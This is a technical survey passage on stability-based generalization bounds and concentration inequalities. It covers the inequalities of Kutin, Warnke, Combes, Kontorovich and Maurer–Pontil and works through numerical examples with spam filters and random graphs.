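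In general, an exceptional probability of order 1/√n is too large for a concentration inequality. Rakhlin and colleagues illustrate this with n points drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and a function that is 0 if most of them lie above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Changing one point has no effect unless the points are almost evenly split, which happens with probability of order 1/√n. But the function takes the values 0 and 1 with probability about 1/2 each, so it is always about 1/2 from its mean.

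The choice between two equally good filters behaves like this function, but the gap does not, because both filters have the same true error and each has a training error close to it. The earlier bound for a finite list of N candidates holds whether or not there are ties. For τ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the two-sided form of the bound requires about 220 examples for two filters and about 875 for a million. Exponential training stability is therefore sufficient for a small gap but not necessary.

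This also weakens Rubinstein and Simma's practical conclusion about irrelevant features. They point out that such features can create ties, since predictors that differ only in how they use an irrelevant feature may have equal true errors. They take the slow stability rate as a sign of poor generalization, and therefore as a reason to remove these features. But with β = 0, an η of order 1/√n still limits the mean gap to order 1/√n, which is no larger than the sampling noise for a single predictor fixed in advance. Removing features can still tighten the bound for a finite list by reducing N, whether or not there are ties.

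## Which weak stability conditions are necessary for learning, 2002 to 2010

The threshold rule and the choice between two tied filters both generalize well, although their η falls far too slowly for Kutin and Niyogi's tail bound. Any stability condition that all successful rules satisfy must therefore be weaker than the one this bound requires. Researchers looking for such a condition used two standards of success, both based on limits rather than failure probabilities. A rule generalizes if its gap tends to zero in probability as n grows. It is consistent for a class of predictors if its mean true error tends to the lowest true error in the class.

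### When some predictor is always right

In the probably approximately correct (PAC) setting, some predictor in a known class labels every example correctly. The learner does not know which predictor this is or how the inputs are distributed. The class is learnable if some learning rule's true error tends to zero at a rate that holds for every distribution of inputs and every choice of correct predictor from the class.

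Kutin and Niyogi use the link described earlier between ERM's η and its mean true error to show that CV stability characterizes learnability. A single η that covers all distributions and all correct predictors can tend to zero exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. If the VC dimension is finite, η tends to zero by uniform convergence. If it is infinite, then for every n the class can label some set of 2n points in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are uniform on these points and fair coin flips decide the labels. A sample of n leaves at least n points unseen, and the rule gets half of those wrong on average. The mean true error is therefore at least 1/4 for some labelling, which means η is at least 1/4 too.

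Kutin and Niyogi's corollary states this equivalence with η = exp(−Kn), a requirement that is too strong for almost any class, not only for thresholds. Suppose two predictors in the class agree at one input and disagree at another, and the second input has probability 1/n and the first has the rest. The sample misses the second input with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, about 0.37. The rule then returns the same predictor whichever of the two is correct, so for one of them it is wrong at the second input. Hence η is at least 0.37/n, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for n = 10,000. Rubinstein and Simma quote the equivalence without the exponential rate. Learnability requires only that η vanish, whereas the tail bound requires it to fall exponentially.

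Outside the PAC setting, vanishing β and η are still enough for ERM to be consistent. Let h* be the best predictor in the class. ERM's training error is at most err_S(h*), which has mean err(h*), and the mean gap is at most β + ηM. Hence

E err(h_S) ≤ err(h*) + β + ηM.

In the example with two constant filters, 51% legitimate mail and n = 10,000, β is 0 and η is 0.00053. The mean true error actually exceeds the best by about 0.00044.

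### Removing an example instead of replacing it

The converse for ERM is harder to prove by replacing an example, because the loss at the new example can fall or rise when that example enters the sample. In *Statistical Learning* (2002) and its journal version, *Learning theory* (2006), Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues removed an example instead. Let h_{−i} be the predictor trained on S without z_i. Leave-one-out CV stability means that ℓ(h_{−i}, z_i) − ℓ(h_S, z_i) tends to zero in probability, at a rate that holds for all distributions.

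For ERM, this difference has a known sign. The predictor h_{−i} has the lowest total loss on the other n − 1 examples. If it also had a lower loss than h_S on z_i, it would beat h_S on the full sample. Removing an example therefore never lowers the loss at that example, and the mean size of the change is

E|ℓ(h_{−i}, z_i) − ℓ(h_S, z_i)| = E err(h_{−i}) − E err_S(h_S).

If the right-hand side tends to zero, ERM is consistent, because its mean training error never exceeds err(h*). Conversely, if ERM is consistent, the mean true error tends to err(h*), and under uniform convergence the mean training error does too. So for bounded losses, leave-one-out CV stability is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent. In *Loose Ends*, Poggio (2010) lists uniform convergence over the class, for all distributions at once, as a third equivalent condition.

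For other rules, leave-one-out CV stability is not enough. For example, a rule could ignore the labels and produce a filter that calls the training messages legitimate and all other mail spam when the number of training messages is even, and does the reverse when it is odd. If no message recurs, removing a message never changes the label that the filter gives it, so the rule has perfect leave-one-out CV stability. But if all mail is legitimate, the gap is 1 for even n and −1 for odd n.

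Mukherjee and colleagues therefore added two conditions for symmetric rules in general: removing an example must also have little effect on the true error and on the training error. In the example, it changes both by 1. Rakhlin and colleagues give a short proof that the three conditions together are sufficient. Let a be the mean absolute change in the loss at the removed example, and let u and v be the root-mean-square changes in the true error and the training error. Their argument yields

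E gen(S)² ≤ M(2a + 4u + 2v) + M²/n.

Their printed theorem gives the term as a instead of 2a, but each half of the proof contributes one a. If a, u and v are all 1/n, with M = 1 and n = 10,000, Chebyshev's inequality gives a 95% margin of 0.13. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound on the mean of gen(S)² shows that the version with replacements needs no extra conditions, because the sample size stays the same.

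### Bias and variance

Rakhlin and colleagues also split the mean of gen(S)² into the square of the mean gap, which they call the bias, and the variance of the gap. By the exchange of examples described earlier, the bias equals the average drop in loss at a point when it enters the sample. For the variance they use the Efron–Stein inequality,

Var f ≤ ½ΣE(f − f_i′)²,

where f_i′ is the value of f after an independent draw replaces input i. The increments D_i from McDiarmid's proof explain why it holds. They are uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of their mean squares. Each D_i averages, over the later inputs, the difference between f and its mean over input i. Averaging cannot increase a mean square, so E D_i² is at most the mean variance of f when only input i varies, which is ½E(f − f_i′)².

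Here a rare large change costs only in proportion to its probability. If f is weakly difference-bounded by (b, c, η), then

Var f ≤ ½n(c² + b²η).

In the running example, with n = 10,000, b = 1 and c = 3/n, an η of 10⁻⁷ gives a 95% margin of 0.138. That is slightly below the margin from Kutin's strong theorem, which required an η about 300 times smaller. The variance bound needs only the weak condition.

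The variance bound does worse when the failure probability must be very small. At 10⁻⁶, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 21 even with η = 0, while Kutin's strong theorem gives 0.32 if η is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Knowing only the average effect of a replacement yields only polynomial bounds like Chebyshev's, because the average gives little information about the worst samples.

For ERM, a small bias is enough by itself. Write the gap as

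gen(S) = [err(h_S) − err(h*)] + [err_S(h*) − err_S(h_S)] + [err(h*) − err_S(h*)].

The first two brackets are never negative. The third is the gap of a fixed predictor, with mean zero and standard deviation at most M/(2√n). The gap of ERM can therefore be negative only through ordinary sampling noise, and

E|gen(S)| ≤ E gen(S) + M/(2√n).

If the mean gap vanishes, so does the gap. ERM thus generalizes exactly when the average change in loss vanishes, even if it vanishes because positive and negative changes cancel. For two tied filters and n = 10,000, the mean gap is 0.0040, so the mean absolute gap is at most 0.009. By Markov's inequality, the absolute gap is then at most 0.18 with probability at least 95%.

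### An inequality for functions that are almost always stable

To get between Chebyshev's inequality and McDiarmid's, Rakhlin and colleagues used higher moments. Suppose f is strongly difference-bounded by (b, c, η). For each sample, let V be the sum over i of the mean squared drop in f when a random draw replaces input i, counting only drops. On good samples V is at most nc², and on bad ones at most nb². By a moment inequality of Boucheron, Bousquet, Lugosi and Massart, the L_q norm of the positive part of f − Ef is at most √(2κq) times the L_q norm of √V, where κ ≈ 1.271. Applying Markov's inequality to the q-th power gives, for every q ≥ 2,

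P(f − Ef > t) ≤ (2κnq/t²)^(q/2) (c^q + b^q η).

The published theorem leaves the factor (2κ)^(q/2) out of the term with η, which does not affect the rates.

A larger q thins the tail on good samples but magnifies the effect of bad ones, because η is weighted by (b/c)^q relative to the main term. In the running example, b/c is 3,333. Reducing the main term to 0.04 at t = 0.20 requires a q of about 6.4, and η must then be below 5 × 10⁻²⁴. At this sample size, the inequality is clearly worse than Kutin's.

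Its advantage is that q can be chosen according to how fast η falls. If η = exp(−n^θ) for some θ > 0 and c falls faster than 1/√n by some power of n, letting q grow as a suitable power of n gives roughly the exponential rate of Kutin's strong theorem. If η is only 1/n² and c is of order 1/n, Kutin's additive term does not shrink with n, but q = 2 gives a failure probability of order 1/n at any fixed deviation. Removing the factor n from Kutin's term, as described earlier, gives the same rate.

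### Learning when uniform convergence fails

The proof that consistent ERM must be stable used uniform convergence to control the training error. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) studied Vapnik's general learning setting, which is broader and in which uniform convergence may not hold. In this setting, h can be something other than a predictor, such as a set of cluster centres or a probability density, and ℓ(h, z) is its loss on example z. A problem is learnable if some rule's mean true error approaches the lowest possible value at a rate that holds for all distributions. A classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds, in which case ERM learns it.

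In their counterexample, the learner must choose a vector h of length at most 1, with infinitely many coordinates, that is close to a random point x. Each example reveals each coordinate of x with probability 1/2, and the loss is the distance between h and x over the revealed coordinates. Suppose x is always 0, but the learner does not know this. The best choice is then h = 0, which has a loss of 0.

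After n examples, any given coordinate is hidden with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so with infinitely many coordinates, some are always hidden. A vector of length 1 along a hidden coordinate has a training error of 0. Its true error is 1/2, because the next example reveals that coordinate half the time. The largest gap between training error and true error over the class is therefore at least 1/2 for every n, and ERM may return such a vector.

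A tiny change to the loss forces ERM to make this mistake. The change adds 0.01 × 2⁻ʲ(h_j − 1)² for each coordinate j, which slightly rewards moving every coordinate towards 1. On a hidden coordinate, nothing in the data offsets this reward. Without the limit on length, the minimizer would set that coordinate to 1, so with the limit it must have length exactly 1. Its true error is then at least 1/2, compared with 0.01 for h = 0. With ten examples, the first hidden coordinate is on average the 1,024th, where the reward is about 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.

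Adding a penalty λ‖h‖² solves the problem. Without the length limit, the penalized minimizer sets a hidden coordinate to 0.01 × 2⁻ʲ/(0.01 × 2⁻ʲ + λ), which is practically 0. More generally, the strong convexity argument given earlier for regularized rules bounds β by a constant divided by λn in any number of dimensions. With λ of order 1/√n, the mean true error is within order 1/√n of the best possible.

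The penalty does not work by shrinking the class. If one limits h to length r instead, a hidden coordinate still produces a gap of r/2. No r chosen in advance suits every distribution, because r would have to tend to 0 when x is always 0 and to 1 when x is always the first unit vector.

### Every learnable problem has a stable rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then proved that a problem is learnable if and only if some stable rule has nearly the lowest training error on average. Their stability condition must hold for all samples, replacements and test points, but it limits only the average change in loss over the position of the replaced example. The proof that such a rule is consistent is the same as for ERM, with one extra term for the rule's excess training error.

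The proof of the converse starts with any rule A that learns the problem and defines a new rule that runs A on the first √n examples and ignores the rest. Replacing an ignored example has no effect, so the change in loss, averaged over all n positions, is at most M/√n. With n = 10,000, the new rule uses 100 examples and its average change is at most 0.01M. The new rule still learns, though more slowly, and its training error is close to its true error because it does not use most of the sample.

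We still need to show that this training error is nearly the lowest possible. Suppose we draw k examples at random from S, with k small enough that repeats are unlikely, and train A on them. These examples behave like k draws from the unknown distribution, so the resulting hypothesis has nearly the lowest true error. They are also k independent draws from the uniform distribution on S, under which the true error is the training error on S. Since A learns under every distribution, the hypothesis also has nearly the lowest training error on S. It was trained on only k of the n examples, so its training error on S is close to its true error. The lowest training error therefore approaches the lowest true error in every learnable problem, even if ERM fails.

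This also removes the need for uniform convergence in the result of Mukherjee and colleagues. If ERM is consistent, the problem is learnable, so the mean training error of ERM tends to the lowest true error. Leave-one-out CV stability is therefore equivalent to consistency for ERM in the general setting as well.

The theorem is little help in identifying which rules are good in practice, since its stable rule throws away most of the data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also left open whether any well-known application is learnable without uniform convergence. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) still consider it unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical neural networks.

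A consistent rule with nearly minimal training error can also fail leave-one-out CV stability. For example, a rule could choose between the two constant filters by majority label, except when the spam share is within 0.0083 of one half, where it chooses by whether the number of spam messages is odd or even. For n = 10,000, its training error is at most 0.017 above the minimum, and it generalizes because there are only two filters. But if half of all mail is spam, removing a spam message usually switches the filter. The absolute change in loss at a removed message then averages about 0.45, although the average signed change is small because increases and decreases nearly cancel. Choosing between two constant filters is a classification problem, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that this cannot happen in supervised classification.

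### Average stability and rare failures

Stability on average controls the mean error but does not make failures exponentially rare, since a failure with probability 0.008 may add only 0.008 to the mean. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with a problem in which ERM is consistent and stable on average, both at the rate 1/√n, but its error has no exponential tail.

Each example consists of a number x with a continuous distribution and two independent fair signs, y and s. Two good choices have losses y and −y, each with a true error of 0. Each bad choice consists of a finite set of k points and a sign. Its loss is 1 when x is outside the set and s/(2k) or −s/(2k), depending on the sign, when x is inside, so its true error is 1.

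If the n values of y do not cancel exactly, one of the good choices has a total training loss of −1 or less. A bad choice has its lowest total when it covers exactly the n training points, and even that total is never below −1/2, so ERM makes a good choice. If the values of y do cancel, both good choices have a total of 0, and a bad choice has a lower total unless the values of s cancel too. For n = 10,000, ERM makes a bad choice with probability 0.0079. This probability falls only as 0.8/√n, so bringing it below one in a million takes about 640 billion examples.

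The probability that a replacement switches ERM's choice is of order 1/√n, as it was for the two tied filters. But a switch can now change the true error from 0 to 1, whereas switching between the filters left it unchanged. The finite class also gave an exponential tail for the filters without using stability, and no such class bound is available here. An average over samples does not distinguish the two cases.

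A different rule can still learn this problem with high confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a standard method called boosting the confidence, which trains on several separate parts of the sample and keeps the result with the lowest error on a held-out part. If the 10,000 examples are divided into four parts of 2,500 and ERM is run on three of them, each run makes a bad choice with probability 0.016, so all three do with probability about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Testing on the fourth part almost certainly distinguishes a true error of 0 from one of 1. The failure probability falls by a factor of about 2,000, although ERM is less stable on each part than on the whole sample.

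## Simpler inequalities with an exceptional set, 2015 to 2024

Splitting the sample in this way changes the learning rule. Proving an exponential tail for the original rule still requires an inequality that allows rare large changes, and Kutin's allows them only if η is tiny. Many authors now use one of two later inequalities instead. Lutz Warnke's, published in a journal in 2015 after a 2012 preprint, is a cleaner and more flexible version of Kutin's theorem for the strong condition. Richard Combes's, written in 2015 and revised in 2024, does not restrict the function outside the good set but requires more of it inside.

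### Warnke's typical bounded differences

Warnke begins *On the method of typical bounded differences* with a good event Γ, a set of samples with probability 1 − η. Let x and x′ be two samples that differ only in input k. The condition on f is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c_k if x is in Γ, and |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d_k otherwise.

Only the starting point x has to be good. The user then chooses numbers γ_1, …, γ_n between 0 and 1. For each choice there is a bad event B, which includes every sample outside Γ, such that

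P(B) ≤ ηΣ1/γ_k,

P(f − Ef ≥ t and B does not occur) ≤ exp(−t²/(2Σ(c_k + γ_k(d_k − c_k))²)).

The sum of the two right-hand sides bounds the whole tail, and it is nearly the same as Kutin's bound.

As in Kutin's theorem, a small γ_k keeps the constant close to c_k but raises the upper bound on P(B). Warnke too suggests γ ≈ c/d if all inputs share the same c and d. When η falls faster than any power of n, γ can be much smaller. Warnke often sets it to one over the largest value of |f|, so the worst-case changes add at most 2 to each constant, which is negligible if f counts, say, thousands of triangles in a graph.

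Warnke explains why we can't drop the γ_k by assuming that Γ always holds and adding η to the final probability. The martingale in McDiarmid's proof consists of conditional means, which average over bad samples even when the actual sample is good. Conditioning on Γ doesn't solve the problem, because it generally makes the inputs dependent.

Warnke's proof freezes the martingale when the conditional probability of a bad sample exceeds γ_k, as Kutin's does, but bounds the increments more directly. The increment D_k is the conditional mean at the revealed value of input k minus the average of the conditional means over all its possible values. For each possible value, the condition on f, applied to the sample containing that value, bounds the difference between the two conditional means by c_k plus (d_k − c_k) times the probability that this sample is bad. Averaging over the possible values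 gives the probability of a bad sample given the past, which is at most γ_k until the martingale freezes. Hence |D_k| ≤ c_k + γ_k(d_k − c_k).

This bounds the size of D_k rather than the length of the interval containing it, so the exponent is smaller in magnitude than McDiarmid's by a factor of 4. Warnke recovers the factor when each input has only two possible values. Another version, for inputs that are 0 or 1, uses their variance, as Bernstein's inequality does.

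The event B depends on Γ and the γ_k but not on f. If the same Γ works for 1,000 settings of a learning rule, a bound covering all of them sums the exponential terms over the settings but counts P(B) only once. With P(B) = 0.001 and an allowed failure probability of 5%, this leaves 4.9% for the exponential terms. Counting P(B) separately for each setting would instead contribute 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which makes the bound trivial.

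### Combes's extension argument

Combes, in *An extension of Mcdiarmid’s inequality*, needs no d_k. Let G be a set of samples with probability 1 − η. For any two samples x and x′, let d(x, x′) be the sum of c_i over the inputs in which they differ. If

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for all x and x′ in G,

then for every t ≥ 0,

P(f − E[f | G] ≥ t + ηΣc_i) ≤ η + exp(−2t²/Σc_i²).

Here E[f | G] is the mean of f over good samples only. Outside G, f can take any values at all.

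The proof replaces f with a function g that agrees with it on G and satisfies the bounded-differences condition everywhere:

g(x) = the infimum over x′ in G of f(x′) + d(x, x′).

For x in G, choosing x′ = x gives f(x), and no other choice gives less, because f(x) − f(x′) is at most d(x, x′). So g = f on G. Changing input i of x changes each distance d(x, x′) by at most c_i, so it changes the infimum by at most c_i. The inputs are still independent, since replacing f with g doesn't change their distribution. McDiarmid's inequality therefore applies to g, and f can differ from g only outside G, which adds η to the probability bound.

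The mean of g still has to be compared with that of f. Good samples contribute (1 − η)E[f | G]. At a bad sample, g is at most E[f | G] + Σc_i, because f comes down to its mean or lower somewhere on G and no distance exceeds Σc_i. Weighting this by η gives

Eg ≤ E[f | G] + ηΣc_i,

and the last term is the extra deviation in the theorem.

For a learning rule with c_i of order 1/n, Σc_i is a constant, so the shift is of order η. In the earlier example with n = 10,000 and c = 3/n, if f lies between 0 and 1 and η = 0.001, the 95% margin above the conditional mean is 0.040. Kutin's strong theorem gave a margin of 0.152 and required an η about three million times smaller.

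### Two different means

Combes centres the bound on the conditional mean because rare bad samples can pull the ordinary mean away from the values f usually takes. For example, if f is 2ⁿ when n fair coin tosses all land heads and 0 otherwise, its ordinary mean is 1, but it equals 0 except with probability 2⁻ⁿ. It therefore concentrates around 0, its mean over the good samples. Combes calls the worst-case constants in Kutin's and Warnke's bounds an artefact. That is fair only for the conditional mean, because a bound centred on the ordinary mean must account for how large f can be on bad samples.

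For a bounded function, converting one mean to the other is easy. Splitting the ordinary mean into its good and bad parts gives

Ef − E[f | G] = η(E[f | not G] − E[f | G]).

The two means therefore differ by at most η times the range of f. The generalization gap lies between −M and M, so the conversion adds at most 2ηM to the margin. In the example above, where the range is 1, the margin rises from 0.040 to 0.041.

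Combes's paper bounds the difference between the mean of f and its mean on G by η/(1 − η) times the largest value of |f|, which is too small for functions that take both signs. If f is −1 on G and 1 elsewhere, with η = 0.1, the means differ by 0.2, but the bound is only 0.11. Marcussen, Rubinfeld and Sudan (2025), in *Quality control in sublinear time*, convert between the means for nonnegative functions by setting aside half of the deviation. This is valid when η is small enough, but it divides the exponent by about 4, whereas subtracting η times the range weakens the bound very little.

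### Why single replacements are not enough

The 2024 version of Combes's paper defines the condition for good samples that differ in one entry and treats this as equivalent to the condition on any two good samples. The second condition is stronger, and the proof needs it.

The majority function from the earlier discussion of ties is a counterexample. Let f be 1 if more than half of 10,000 fair coins land heads and 0 otherwise, and let G exclude ties, so that η = 0.008. Single replacements can turn a majority of tails into a majority of heads only by passing through a tie, so no replacement between two good samples changes f. With every c_i = 0, the theorem would imply that f equals its conditional mean except with probability 0.008 in each direction. But f never equals that mean, because the mean is 1/2 and f is always 0 or 1.

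Comparing any two good samples rules this out. A sample with 4,999 heads and one with 5,001 can differ in just two coins, and f differs by 1 between them. With equal constants, every c_i must then be at least 1/2, and the bound is vacuous.

Warnke also gives a version of the condition that compares x and x′ only when both are good and they differ in a single input. The inequality still holds because d_k limits the changes through bad samples and the added term grows to 2γ_k(d_k − c_k)/q_k, where q_k is the smallest probability of any value of input k. For email texts, q_k is too small for this version to be useful.

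Single replacements are enough for Combes's theorem if any sample in G can be turned into any other by changing each differing input once, without leaving G. Warnke and Combes both illustrate their inequalities by counting triangles in a random graph, where this is possible. In a graph with 10,000 nodes, where each pair is joined independently with probability 0.1, adding or removing an edge changes the number of triangles by the number of neighbours its endpoints share. That number can be as high as 9,998 but is usually about 100.

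A graph is good if no pair of nodes shares more than 200 neighbours. By a Chernoff bound, η is below 10⁻⁹. Removing edges never creates shared neighbours, so one can go from one good graph to another through good graphs only, by removing the edges that only the first has and then adding those that only the second has.

McDiarmid's inequality gives a 95% margin of 52% of the expected number of triangles. Combes's inequality reduces this to 1.0%, and the corrections for the mean total fewer than 200 triangles out of an expected 167 million. Warnke's inequality requires a smaller η here, because it multiplies η by the number of pairs, about 50 million, and divides by γ. Raising the limit to 300 shared neighbours makes η small enough for γ = 1/10,000. The margin is then 1.6%, or 0.94% with the version that uses the variance of 0–1 inputs.

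A good set does not help if the constants on it are still too large, as in Combes's example of maximum likelihood estimation. Combes assumes that the average log-likelihood is strongly concave with curvature μ, and bounds the effect of one observation on the estimate by √(2L/(nμ)), where L is the largest difference in log-likelihood between two observations. Restricting the estimate to a neighbourhood of the true parameter keeps L finite. But the squares of these constants sum to 2L/μ for every sample size n, so the margin does not shrink with more data.

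This matters when estimating a coin's probability of heads. If G contains the samples whose estimates lie between 1/4 and 3/4, then μ = 1, L = ln 3, and the 95% margin is 1.8 for a quantity between 0 and 1. The estimate is the share of heads, so McDiarmid's inequality gives a margin of 0.0122 at n = 10,000. Combes extends the same argument to regularized ERM. For Lipschitz losses, the strong convexity argument of Bousquet and Elisseeff gives constants of order 1/n instead.

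### Two classifiers with unequal true errors

All three inequalities apply to ERM over two classifiers whose true errors differ by Δ, with losses between 0 and 1. Kutin's and Warnke's inequalities use the same good set as before, on which no single replacement changes which classifier ERM selects, and the same constants, 1/n and Δ + 1/n.

Combes's inequality needs a different good set, because that one still includes samples on which ERM returns the worse classifier, and some of these differ in only a few examples from samples on which it returns the better one. For the two constant filters, three replacements can change the gap by about Δ, so c_i would have to be about Δ/3. Instead, let G contain only the samples on which ERM returns the better classifier. On G, the gap is always computed for the same classifier, so the gaps of two samples that differ in m examples differ by at most m/n,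 and c_i = 1/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, η is at most exp(−nΔ²/2).

The table gives 95% margins above the ordinary mean for the constant filters at n = 10,000, with γ chosen as small as η permits. These filters depend only on the labels, so each input has two possible values and Warnke's sharper exponent applies.

| Legitimate mail | η, Kutin and Warnke | η, Combes | Margin, Kutin | Margin, Warnke | Margin, Combes |
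|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0021 | 0.022 | none | none | 0.080 |
| 52% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | none | none | 0.0123 |
| 55% | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0245 | 0.0122 | 0.0122 |
| 60% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 0.0245 | 0.0122 | 0.0122 |

Combes's inequality works at 52% with a larger η because it adds η only once. Kutin's and Warnke's bounds contain nη/γ, which is at least 0.051 even for γ = 1. The maximal inequality mentioned earlier removes the factor n from Warnke's bound as well, and with γ = 0.00025 the margin at 52% is then 0.0146.

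At 51%, most of Combes's margin comes from the means: 0.022 for the shift ηΣc_i and 0.044 for the conversion. Both are avoidable here. Combes's formula for g gives the largest extension that satisfies the condition, but the gap of the all-legitimate filter is also an extension, and its mean is exactly 0. Using it for g gives

P(gen(S) ≥ t) ≤ η + exp(−2nt²),

and a margin of 0.0134 above zero. This is just Hoeffding's inequality for the better filter plus the probability that ERM returns the other one. The bound for a finite list gave 0.0136 without any condition on Δ, so in this example even the best of these inequalities gains very little.

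Weak stability limits the effect of single replacements, which is not enough to imply Combes's condition for learning rules in general. As the example shows, one needs to know something more about the rule, such as that it returns the same predictor throughout G.

### Recent uses

Authors who apply Combes's theorem often state the stronger condition. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2021) states it and turns the two-sided inequality into a bound for any failure probability above 2η. *Deviation bound for non-causal machine learning* (2020) uses the theorem because the paper's assumptions limit the differences only with high probability.

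Marcussen and colleagues use this inequality to test whether a large graph has about as many k-cliques, sets of k mutually joined nodes, as a random graph would. Their algorithm samples nodes and counts the cliques among them, starting with the smallest cliques. A graph that passes the checks for smaller cliques has few unusually dense parts, so replacing one sampled node usually changes the next count only slightly. For edge probability p, the number of queries is a power of 1/p whose exponent grows in proportion to k. Approximate counting on arbitrary graphs can require an exponent that grows as k².

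Ties are also a problem in *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs*, which studies a method that picks the highest-scoring causal order of a set of variables. The paper assumes a fixed tie-breaking rule and warns that without one the chosen order could jump and invalidate any bounded-differences bound. A fixed rule makes the choice unique but does not by itself prevent jumps, as the two constant filters showed.

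## Unbounded differences controlled by their tails or moments, 2014 to 2026

Inequalities with an exceptional set suit functions that change a lot on a few rare samples and little on the rest. With an unbounded loss, a label's effect on the error grows with its size, so no threshold separates typical changes from exceptional ones. Since 2014, several authors have instead bounded how often replacing one example has an effect of each size.

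Take the earlier rule that predicts the average training label, but with the absolute error |prediction − y| as its loss instead of the squared error. Changing one label from y to y′ moves the prediction by |y − y′|/n, so the loss at any test point changes by at most that much. The true error therefore changes by at most |y − y′|/n. The training error changes by at most 2|y − y′|/n, because the changed label is also one of the n labels on which the learner measures it. Together, these changes move the gap by at most

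H(y, y′) = 3|y − y′|/n.

If the labels are unbounded, so is H, and McDiarmid's inequality gives no bound on the gap. Yet for standard normal labels and n = 10,000, the gap exceeds 0.01 only about 5% of the time.

### The sub-Gaussian diameter

Kontorovich found Kutin's weak theorem unwieldy and objected in 2014 that its conditions are too restrictive. Kutin and Niyogi point out that only the simplified theorem assumes an exponentially small η. But every version requires a finite limit b on the largest change, so none covers even the average of n normal variables.

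Kontorovich replaces b with a distance ρ(x, x′) between the old and new values of an input. Replacing x by x′ must change f by at most ρ(x, x′), whatever the other inputs are. If x and x′ are independent draws, the sub-Gaussian diameter is the smallest s for which

E cosh(λρ(x, x′)) ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every λ.

It is finite if large distances are about as rare as they are between normal variables. With s_i as the diameter for input i, the inequality is

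P(|f − Ef| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2Σs_i²)).

The proof changes one step of McDiarmid's. Given the first i − 1 inputs, the increment D_i is the change in f when the observed value x replaces an independent draw x′, averaged over x′ and the later inputs. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of exp(λD_i) is at most the mean of exp(λ × change) before this averaging. Since x and x′ have the same distribution, swapping them reverses the sign of the change but leaves this second mean the same, so it equals the mean of cosh(λ × change). That is at most E cosh(λρ), which is at most exp(λ²s_i²/2). This bound is a constant, so it comes out of the expectation as before.

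If no distance exceeds c, then s is at most c, and the exponent is a quarter of McDiarmid's. Kontorovich did not know whether this loss is avoidable. For standard normal inputs with ρ = |x − x′|, s is √2. The inequality gives a two-sided 95% margin of 0.038 for the average of 10,000 such inputs, about twice the true value of 0.0196. For the average-label rule, the one-sided margin is 0.104, ten times the true value, but McDiarmid's inequality gives no finite margin.

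To obtain a generalization bound, Kontorovich assumes that changing any training example, or the test point, from z to z′ changes the loss by at most βρ(z, z′). The gap then changes by at most 3βρ(z, z′), and

P(gen(S) − E gen(S) > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(18nβ²s²)).

Kontorovich describes this as apparently the first stability bound for unbounded losses. As in Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem, β must shrink faster than 1/√n.

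The published bound on the mean gap, β²s²/2, cannot be right in general. Doubling the loss doubles both the mean gap and β but quadruples the bound, so any positive mean gap would exceed the bound if the loss were scaled down far enough. Exchanging examples gives a mean gap of at most βEρ(z, z′), which is at most βs.

The assumption about the test point is also far too strict. Under absolute error, raising a test label by 1 can raise the loss by 1, so β cannot be below 1 if the distance between two labels is |y − y′|. Kontorovich's own application to nearest-neighbour regression uses this loss and distance, but relies on a heuristic argument that β is of order 1/n, so the application is undermined. Bounding the gap directly does not require this assumption, because the same change to a label affects only one of the n terms in the training error. This is why applying the inequality directly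 to the gap worked for the average-label rule.

Kontorovich also conjectured that a suitable distance exists whenever Kutin and Niyogi's conditions hold, which would make the new inequality informative whenever theirs is. The choice between two constant filters is a counterexample. If 60% of mail is legitimate, replacing a legitimate message with spam at a tie changes the gap by 0.2. The distance between the two kinds of message must then be at least 0.2, even though samples this close to a tie have a total probability of about 10⁻⁹¹. The resulting 95% margin is at least 34, compared with 0.049 from Kutin's strong theorem. Because the distance depends only on the old and new values of one input, it can account for extreme inputs but not for rare combinations of ordinary ones.

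### Exponential and heavier tails

Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-Type Concentration Inequalities*, allow effects with exponential tails, which are heavier than normal ones. They fix all inputs but one and look at how far f strays from its mean as that input varies. To measure the tail of this variation, they divide its L_p norm by p and take the largest result over all p ≥ 1. This is finite for an exponential distribution, whose L_p norms grow in proportion to p. If it is at most c for each input and all values of the others, then

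P(f − Ef > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(4e²nc² + 2ect)).

The tail is Gaussian for small t, where the first term in the denominator dominates, and only exponential once t exceeds 2enc and the second term dominates. In learning problems c is typically of order 1/n, so the change occurs at a deviation that stays fixed as n grows, and a margin of order 1/√n lies well within the Gaussian range.

Suppose the labels in the average-label rule have a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|y|). Then c is 4.5/n, and for n = 10,000 Maurer and Pontil's 95% margin is 0.43. Chebyshev's inequality, with the Efron–Stein bound on the variance, gives a smaller margin of 0.19. But at a failure probability of one in a million, Maurer and Pontil's margin is 0.93, while Chebyshev's is 42.

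Maurer and Pontil also bound the largest gap over a class of linear predictors with absolute error. If the inputs and labels have exponential tails, this gap exceeds its mean by an amount of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), as for bounded losses. The Rademacher average still controls the mean.

Both this condition and Kontorovich's must hold for all values of the other inputs. This rules out the average-label rule with squared error, because the effect of changing one label grows with the average of the others, which has no upper limit. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári's L_q stability (2019) avoids this problem by taking the L_q norm of the change in loss over the whole random sample, so samples with an extreme average are weighted by their probability.

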